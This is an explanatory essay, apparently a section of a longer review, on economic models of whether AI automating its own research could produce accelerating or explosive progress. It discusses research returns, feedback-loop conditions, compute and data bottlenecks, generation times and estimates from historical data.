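This is the simple equation dX/dt = X^p with p = λ + φ. Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same condition as r being above 1.

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 AI researchers, λ is 1, and efficiency first doubles after six months. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If r is 1.5, twice as many researchers have 1.59 times as much work to do, so each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. If r is 0.75, they have 2.52 times as much work, so each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before.

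| Doubling | AI researchers at the start | Research needed, r = 1.5 | Months, r = 1.5 | Research needed, r = 0.75 | Months, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.59 | 4.8 | 2.52 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2.52 | 3.8 | 6.35 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4 | 3.0 | 16 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 6.35 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 15.1 |

The research needed for each later doubling of efficiency is a multiple of what the first one took. At r = 1, every doubling takes six months, so efficiency rises 32-fold (five doublings) in 30 months. At r = 1.5, the same rise takes 20 months, and in the equation efficiency becomes infinite after 29. At r = 0.75, the 32-fold rise takes 50 months.

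The value of r determines whether the doublings get shorter, but how quickly they shorten also depends on λ, which is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If r is still 1.5 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the singularity moves from month 29 to month 55. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore treats the diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate parameter. It also adds an initial speed-up from automation and an upper limit on how good software can get.

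If r is below 1, progress in this model can't keep accelerating on its own, but a large initial speed-up can still produce several years of very fast progress. Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after AI can do all the research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every year and automation makes progress ten times as fast. With r at 0.75 and λ at 1, progress slows from then on, but efficiency doubles ten times before the pace is back to one doubling a year. That is a 1,000-fold improvement in about three and a half years, instead of the ten it would have taken without automation.

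Eth and Davidson conclude from past data that r probably exceeds 1. Epoch AI explains that researchers usually test this by checking whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that this work has used flawed data and models.

### The graph model

Eth and Davidson's condition relies on a 1% rise in efficiency producing exactly 1% more research effort. That holds if better algorithms only provide more copies of the same researcher and research requires no other input. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption by making AI capability, C, a separate variable that depends on algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training. They hold that computing power fixed at first.

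They draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps to produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the strength of that link. Two loops start and end at algorithmic efficiency:

- In the self-loop, existing efficiency directly affects the discovery of further improvements. Its strength is φ, as in Jones's equation.
- In the core loop, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI discovers improvements faster.

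Elasticities multiply along a loop. If 1% more efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, the core loop has a strength of 0.6. The strengths of the two loops then add up, because both affect the same rate of discovery. With m for the elasticity of discovery with respect to capability, and c for the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

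φ + m × c > 1

The left-hand side corresponds to p in the simple equation. If φ is 0.2 and the core loop is 0.6, the total is 0.8, and progress slows unless people or chips are added from outside.

Researchers have no good direct measurement of m, so Cunningham and colleagues split it in two. They assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute combine into a single quantity of research effort, R, and that AI capability affects discovery only through R. Then m equals λ × b, where λ is now the elasticity of discovery with respect to total research effort and b is the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability. The condition becomes:

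φ + λ × b × c > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides gives λ × b × c > 1 − φ. As long as φ is below 1, we can divide by 1 − φ without reversing the inequality:

[λ / (1 − φ)] × b × c > 1

The term in brackets is the return to research, so the condition is simply:

r × b × c > 1

The product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research (r), the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. This form is convenient because researchers can estimate r from historical data. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

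Eth and Davidson's model is the special case in which b × c equals 1. In general, r above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate. If r is 1.5 and b × c is 0.5, their product is 0.75 and the loop is too weak. If r is 0.75 and b × c is 1.6, their product is 1.2 and progress accelerates. The second case could arise if better algorithms made AI researchers much better at research as well as cheaper to run.

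To estimate b, Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating the effective number of AI researchers as K × C^γ, where K is the computing power that runs them and C is their capability. The exponent γ measures the value of making AI researchers more capable relative to running more of them. If γ is 0.5, quadrupling their capability is worth as much as doubling their number. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, b equals γ times the share of the budget that pays for running AI researchers.

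Automation can strengthen the loop even if γ stays the same. With γ at 0.5, a company that spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI has a b of 0.05. If the share rises to six tenths, b rises to 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the loop is too weak to pass the threshold today, but that could change as companies hand more research to AI.

Using a single quantity R relies on the large assumption that AI effort runs into diminishing returns exactly as human effort has. The historical r, like φ, could be too low for AI because of the burden of learning. It would be too high if AI were mostly good at finding small improvements that soon run out.

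### Revenue and chips

The models so far have assumed a fixed stock of chips. But more capable AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop. The income can be the output of the whole economy, as in Hanson's view of AI progress, or the revenue of a single AI company.

Money can speed up AI progress in two ways. It can pay for training compute and data, which raise capability directly, or for experiments and AI researchers, which speed up the search for better algorithms. In principle, the first route could make AI progress accelerate even if algorithms never improved, as long as each generation earned enough to buy a much larger training run for the next.

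With several stocks growing at once, no single elasticity gives the answer. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse such networks of feedback loops, and Cunningham and colleagues use their condition:

ρ(M) > 1

M is a table of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage increase in the units a stock gains per year when that stock or another one is 1% larger. The dominant eigenvalue, ρ(M), measures the combined strength of all the loops in the table.

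Suppose there are only two stocks, algorithms and chips, and 1% more of either speeds up its own accumulation by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. Neither loop is self-sustaining alone, since 0.6 is below 1. But if both stocks rise by 1%, each accumulates 1.1% faster. Here ρ(M) is 1.1, which is above 1, so the two stocks accelerate together.

The same test reproduces the result for Aghion and colleagues' fully automated economy, in which the two stocks are ideas and machines. If we ignore wear on the machines, the dominant eigenvalue is above 1 exactly when φ is above 0.

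Forethought distinguishes two hardware loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. Even if better software can't sustain acceleration alone, it may when combined with better chips, or with chips that are both better and more plentiful. The hardware loops would be slower than the software loop because new chip factories take years to build.

Davidson and colleagues also simulated their model with values based on recent AI trends. Fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. This shows that a little automation outside software can have a large effect, but the six-year figure is only as reliable as the elasticities used to calculate it. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That condition is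 demanding, because in Aghion and colleagues' model with essential human tasks, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produced only a constant growth rate.

Economists disagree less about the value of automating production. Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, finds that fully automating production would by itself raise economic growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own. So even if the software loop is weak, growth could still accelerate through factories and robots, though more slowly and perhaps, as in Hanson's model, with more machines rather than smarter ones.

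### Whether these models answer Sandberg

In one sense, economists wrote down Sandberg's missing model in 2017. Aghion and colleagues describe a unit of AI that improves its own cognitive productivity, X, according to dX/dt = X^(1 + φ), and present it as Good's intelligence explosion. But they had no basis for setting the exponent, so the equation restates the claim that the loop is strong without giving a reason to believe it.

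The later models go further by deriving the exponent from separate links. Someone who expects an explosion and someone who doesn't can now say which of r, b and c they disagree about, and data could in principle prove one side wrong. Yudkowsky had already asked each side to state the returns it believed in.

The graph model also solves part of the problem of scale that troubled Chalmers and Bostrom. In this model, whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates doesn't depend on how we number levels of capability. If we replace the capability score C with its square, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the score by twice as large a percentage as before, but each 1% rise in the score adds half as much research effort, so the product b × c stays the same.

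Sandberg's question was about intelligence, and efficiency is at best an input to it. If c falls as algorithms improve, efficiency can grow quickly while AI gets only slightly more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to the condition to allow for this, and that term does depend on the scale.

These models also represent intelligence by a single number. Eth and Davidson's simplest case uses only a count of equally good AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' baseline has one score for capability, although an extension separates the abilities useful for AI research from those useful elsewhere. Neither version explains what a much more intelligent researcher could discover that many ordinary ones could not. The exponent γ could account for such a difference, but its value has to come from outside the model.

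Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the way people, AI and experiments combine to produce progress depends on "the returns to intelligence" and on how AI differs from people, and that researchers understand both poorly. Their solution is to measure the elasticity directly, without explaining it. A doctor can measure how strongly a patient responds to a drug without knowing how the drug works, and a company could likewise measure how much faster its research goes with a slightly better model.

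That works for the next model or two. It can't show how the loop behaves all the way from human ability to superintelligence, because the elasticities may change. If the total strength of the loops, φ + m × c, starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with each tenfold gain in efficiency, acceleration ends after a 10,000-fold gain. Whether AI would then be far beyond human ability or only somewhat better depends on the returns to intelligence, which the models don't determine. The models provide an answer to Sandberg on how an intelligence explosion could start, but his difficulty with superhuman minds still applies to how far it could go.

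## Bottlenecks and delays that could weaken the loop

A feedback loop that is strong when AI first takes over research can weaken as AI improves. Better AI supplies more research labour, but research also needs chips, data and time, which may not keep up. AI may also improve some parts of model development much faster than others.

### A hundred times as many researchers

Experimental compute could limit progress no matter how many AI researchers a company can run. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. Economists call the two substitutes if this elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, the scarcer one limits research.

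Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers, all as good as its current ones, but no more chips. The table gives its research effort as a multiple of the original level, calculated with economists' standard formula for a constant elasticity of substitution, with equal weight on labour and compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
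|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort is 2/(1/K + 1/L), where K is compute and L is labour, both starting at 1. If K stays at 1, research effort can at most double, however much L grows.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a loop in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. If compute and labour are substitutes, efficiency explodes when λ + φ is above 1, as in Eth and Davidson's simplest case. If they are complements, φ alone must be above 1, but then a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, the long-run strength of the loop is 1.5 for substitutes and 0.5 for complements.

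It is unclear how far more labour could make up for a shortage of chips. With more labour, a laboratory could design its experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and learn more from small tests. But researchers eventually have to try their ideas in large experiments, and more labour cannot replace the chips those require.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from how companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by using much more compute per employee. In their model, compute per employee rises by σ% when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations,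 each for one company in one year.

Their baseline calculation treats compute itself as the input to research. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their second calculation uses the number of near-frontier experiments as the input. These are tests run at close to the scale of the largest models, so each one needs more compute as those models grow. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power became cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

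The two results have opposite implications for an explosion, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. An error in that fraction would do no harm if the true fraction were constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be distorted. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one rather than the assumed one to three. The two ratios may be based on different definitions of experiments, but a gap this large shows how little outsiders know about research compute.

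The assumption of a constant fraction weakens the second estimate most. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so a constant fraction implies that this number never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out. The estimate then depends only on whether companies employed fewer people, for a given amount of training compute, when wages rose relative to chip prices. The headcounts used to test this include staff who do no research.

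The baseline estimate of the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when compute prices are calculated differently. Adding training compute to the baseline equation should have left the elasticity unchanged if the equation were correct, but the estimate fell to about zero. These companies were also expanding their staff and computing power together, so their history is weak evidence of what would happen if only the number of researchers rose a hundredfold.

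Even if near-frontier experiments are essential, AI might learn to draw the same conclusions from smaller ones. If it needed experiments only a tenth as large, the same chips could run ten times as many. In the first row of the table, 100 times as many researchers would then raise research effort about 18-fold instead of 1.98-fold. But there would still be a limit to how much adding researchers could raise research effort, at 20-fold instead of 2-fold. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

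### Research that still needs people

Human labour can also be a bottleneck if AI agents lack some ability that research requires, such as "taste", the judgement to pick promising ideas. In Aghion and colleagues' model, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, research speeds up at most fourfold as long as people still do half the tasks.

That limit can rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements but lets the share that only people can do shrink as AI improves. Each 1% rise in the level of technology cuts this share by μ%. Suppose μ is 0.5 and people start with half the tasks. When technology has improved fourfold, their share has fallen to a quarter, and the limit on research speed has risen from 4 to 16. After another fourfold improvement, the limit is 64, so people still hold research back, but by less each time.

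This is a good reply if μ is large. If AI gets better at the tasks it already does but takes over few new ones, μ is close to zero and the limit barely moves. The model also leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, so we can't conclude from it that removing the human bottleneck would be enough.

### Algorithms that need more chips

Better algorithms may also be of limited use without larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

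The researchers started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text as well as before. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network it displaced. At this small scale, all the changes they tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for changes they didn't test still keeps the total gain below 100 times.

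Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Their fitted curves imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

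Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically, and the benefits of both depend on scale.

When gains depend on scale, measured efficiency can rise even if nobody invents anything. Suppose a company trains the same improved type of transformer with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. If the company stopped adding compute, the advantage over the LSTM would stop growing. Limited compute could also hide good ideas, because a method that helps greatly in large training runs may show little benefit in small tests.

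If chips stopped growing, a loop based only on software would therefore lose part of what looked like algorithmic progress in the past. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. The usual model makes AI capability equal to A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. They replace it with:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only until A equals T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more, whereas in the usual model capability would reach 100,000.

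The same appendix offers another explanation for the evidence. Companies had rapidly growing computing power, so their researchers looked for algorithms that made good use of it and had little reason to look for methods suited to scarce chips. If the stock of chips were fixed, AI researchers could search for algorithms that get more out of training runs of the size available, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

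The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019. This gives the reply some support, because the target stayed the same and the training runs got smaller. But companies were adding chips during that time, and researchers may have found some of the more efficient methods by working on larger models. So it isn't clear that progress would have been as fast with a fixed stock of chips.

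The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from tiny models to very large ones. Changing the gap between the two fitted exponents by 25% in either direction moves the estimated total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. Their study also covers progress only through 2023, before reasoning models. There is good evidence that past gains depended on scale, but only weak evidence about how much progress would remain without more chips.

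### Generation time

Training and testing a new model also takes time. In most equations for the loop, progress is continuous, so each small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ord argues that a real loop goes in rounds, because AI has to develop an improvement and put it into use before that improvement can help with another. The length of a round is called the generation time.

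To see why this matters, take the continuous equation dA/dt = A², where A is AI ability and time is in years. Starting from 1, A becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose that the gain arrives in rounds of one year each:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in successive years. This growth is far faster than exponential, but ability never reaches infinity. Larger gains each year would not change that, because by any date the loop has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount.

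A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. A thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, the total time stays finite, and ability becomes infinite within it even if each round adds only one unit.

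Ord formalizes this as a theorem with two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. Even enormous gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, as in the logarithmic equation that Sandberg discusses. Ord suggests that a similar equation, dA/dt = A × ln A, could apply if AI researchers benefited a little from each other's work, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Such growth is a narrow exception among continuous equations, but if the generation time has a minimum, faster-than-exponential growth never reaches a singularity.

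Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. Developing the next generation of chipmaking machinery takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, within seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out.

A minimum generation time is a strong objection to a literal singularity but a much weaker one to an intelligence explosion. Suppose each round raises ability by 50%, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. With a minimum of one month per round, acceleration stops after 24 rounds, in the tenth year, when ability is already about 17,000 times its starting level. Growth is only exponential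 after that, but ability still multiplies about 130-fold every year.

Ord considers a path like this plausible, with ability eventually levelling off near some upper limit. The limit could come from the algorithms, the hardware or the training data, and it could be well below what is physically possible. The danger of an explosion would depend more on that limit and on the minimum generation time than on whether the simplified equation contains a singularity. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

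### Data and tasks that are easy to check

If data is scarce, more efficient algorithms may improve AI less. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. For example, developers remove low-quality text before the main training and pay for custom-made examples to use after it. Filtering seems to give a one-time gain, so it could not sustain the loop for long.

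The researcher Anson Ho and colleagues reply that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, so it reduces the need for new data. AI could also produce some of the data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. AI systems could design more of these tasks for their successors.

Training AI with rewards works best when a computer can check the answer automatically. A program can test code or check a mathematical proof, but it can't easily judge a business strategy. Ord points out that much recent progress relied on rewards that a computer can verify, and that performance may level off where no such rewards exist. Existing training data also contains little of the knowledge that people find hard to put into words.

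Progress could therefore accelerate in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. The core loop depends only on narrow capability, so efficiency could accelerate while broad progress slows. Suppose efficiency doubles in six months and then again in three. If the first doubling adds 6 points of broad capability and the second adds 2, broad capability rises by 1 point a month at first and then by two thirds of a point a month.

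Some measures of AI would not reveal all of a model's weaknesses. If a model became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, its time horizon would in principle become infinite. But Ord notes that the model could still be worse than people at learning from few examples, or at creative work.

A narrow acceleration would still matter, because it would probably include much of programming and mathematics and might spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning while in use, which would quickly help in other areas. But they think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. If they are right, an early acceleration in AI research would be poor evidence that superintelligence is close.

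### When one component holds back the rest

The same unevenness can slow progress within AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary components whose compute costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the components, overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Let both components start at 2. Each then accounts for half the cost, and overall efficiency is 1. Suppose that AI can improve only the second component:

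| Improvement in component 2 | A1 | A2 | Overall efficiency A | Component 2's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2-fold | 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10-fold | 2 | 20 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100-fold | 2 | 200 | 1.98 | 1% |

The first tenfold improvement raises overall efficiency by 82%, and the next raises it by only 9%. The last column also gives the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to component 2. When component 2 accounts for 1% of the cost, making it 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by only about 0.01%, and the loop has almost stopped.

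This would produce the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. For a while the loop can be strong enough to sustain itself, and an observer who measured it then might expect an explosion. It stalls as the component that AI does not improve comes to dominate the cost. It can also stall if the component that AI improves is close to its natural limit.

But a stall could be temporary. If AI later learned to improve the first component 100-fold as well, overall efficiency would rise from 1.98 to 100. Progress might then come in spurts, with pauses that last until AI can improve whatever is holding progress back.

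Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new network architectures. In the past, new architectures mattered more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023, measured logarithmically, while improvements that work equally well at any scale multiplied efficiency only about 2.6-fold. An AI that was good only at small, quickly tested changes might use up those gains early and then have to wait for people to find the next architecture.

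## Estimates of research returns from past data

The strength of the loop depends partly on r, the return to research, and every estimate of r so far comes from records of human research. The simplest method is to divide the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times research effort doubled. This method is correct only if research caused the improvement and both quantities grew at steady rates.

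### Chips and the whole economy

The best-known collection of such records is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It is the source of Thorstad's figure for computer chips, that the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number still doubled about every two years, so yearly research effort also rose about 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in the same period, so r was about 5.

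This very high return is compatible with the industry's research productivity having fallen by a factor of 18, because research productivity here means percentage growth per unit of research, which falls whenever φ is below 1. If λ is 1, r exceeds 1 as long as φ is above 0. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not evidence that r is below 1.

Bloom and his co-authors found an r of only about 0.32 for the whole United States economy. To satisfy r × b × c > 1, b × c would have to exceed 3 if AI research resembled the whole economy, but only about 0.2 if it resembled chips. The value of r for AI therefore can't be inferred from other industries.

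Even the figure for the whole economy may not measure the effect of research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the data. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research inputs grew 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 0.27 for r. But the result would be the same if productivity had risen for reasons unrelated to research, in which case the true r would be zero.

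To check, they added random fluctuations to Jones's equation and fitted it to the yearly data. Their best estimate of r was about 0.25, close to the original. But they could not rule out that λ is zero, meaning that research had no effect (p = 0.13). The two series rose together so closely that 67 years of data were about as informative as three independent observations for estimating λ and φ separately.

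Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research affected productivity at all. Research may well have had an effect, but anyone who relies on the estimate needs other reasons to believe it did.

### Chess engines and other software

Software offers a closer comparison with AI, and in one case the data are much better. Erdil and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2024 on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They counted each gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, since doubling the computing power would add roughly that many. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on the program's shared testing platform.

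Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23% a year, so dividing the two gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full equation gives 0.83. Division fails here because efficiency growth had not settled at a steady rate. With an r of 0.83 and testing growing at 23% a year, it would eventually settle at about 19% a year, so the observed 55% reflects an early period of fast gains. Efficiency also jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

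This time the statistical test found an effect of research effort (p = 0.004). But people may have run more tests whenever the program looked promising, in which case the prospect of progress would also have increased effort. The standard error is 0.15, so an r slightly above 1 is also compatible with the data. Because the input is a count of tests, the estimate is closer to a return on experimental compute than to a return on researchers.

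For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run rate of progress each. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field and started from a deliberately vague assumption about r, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed that range considerably:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
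| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes values below 1, and that field has the least solid data on progress. Its two-year doubling time comes from a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

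The choice of whom to count matters at least as much as these ranges suggest. The computer vision estimate counts authors who work on both vision and deep learning, a group that doubled about every 13 months. If the relevant group were instead all image processing researchers, and their number doubled every four years, the same progress would imply an r of about 5. New fields are especially prone to this problem because they start small and grow quickly, while the older fields they borrow ideas from grow slowly.

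Later models often reduce this spread to a single number. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a typical software return of 1.25, taken from Erdil and colleagues' work. It allows for about tenfold uncertainty in the parameter it derives from that figure. Eth and Davidson, who put r above 1, also draw on several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measure effort by the number of human researchers.

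Counting only people makes r too high if other research inputs grew faster. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. Counting researchers alone gives an r of about 1.6. Now suppose experimental compute quadruples every year and companies spend as much on it as on researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure total effort by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by their shares of research spending. Effort then grows 2.8-fold a year, and r falls to about 1.06. These figures are invented, but AI companies have expanded their computing power very quickly, so this is a serious objection to estimates that count only people.

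### How fast AI algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency, the other half of the calculation, is no more certain. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they usually infer it from the improvement in models that extra training compute cannot explain. If a company used twice as much compute as researchers assumed, they would mistake the effect of the extra compute for a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Compute figures for models released since 2024 are especially uncertain.

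Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, a threefold gain in efficiency. Their estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain in pretraining efficiency depends on scale, and put it at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

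Two newer estimates cover the entire development process, including the training after pretraining. In 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated 3.5-fold a year. In February 2026, Ho estimated tenfold a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

If research effort triples every year, these estimates imply very different returns:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
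|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Entire process | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Ho, 2026 | Entire process | 10-fold | 2.10 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Much recent progress has come from training models to reason, which happens after pretraining, so the pretraining estimates leave it out. The broader estimates are more relevant to an intelligence explosion, but they depend more on what outsiders assume about recent models. The two broader estimates also differ from each other by almost a factor of three.

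*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which calibrates its model with recent data, also finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The model's central estimate of that rate is almost exactly what an explosion would need, and 49% of its simulations end in one. A modest revision to the efficiency figures could therefore move the result either way.

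### Is an ECI point worth 15% more research?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these figures to test whether the loop is already self-sustaining. Their condition is r × b × c > 1, where r is how strongly efficiency responds to research effort, b is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and c is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

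They estimate c from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, doubling the compute added about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a c of 6.5 on their scale. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much, which may be wrong if the gains depend on scale.

They have almost no evidence about b, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

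b > 1 / (r × c) = 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

With fixed compute, gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more efficiency. When r is 1, research effort must rise by the same percentage to keep efficiency growing at its old rate. A model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to maintain that rate, and progress speeds up if it raises effort by more. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

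The only available comparison is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. If all of that uplift came with the 16 points, the rise per point is:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

This is about 9%, well short of 15%. The product r × b × c is then about 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration.

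The result is sensitive to r. The next table keeps the fourfold uplift and the value of c, and changes only the return to research:

| Return to research, r | Required rise in effort per ECI point | Product r × b × c at the fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 1.8 | 8.5% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 1.13 |

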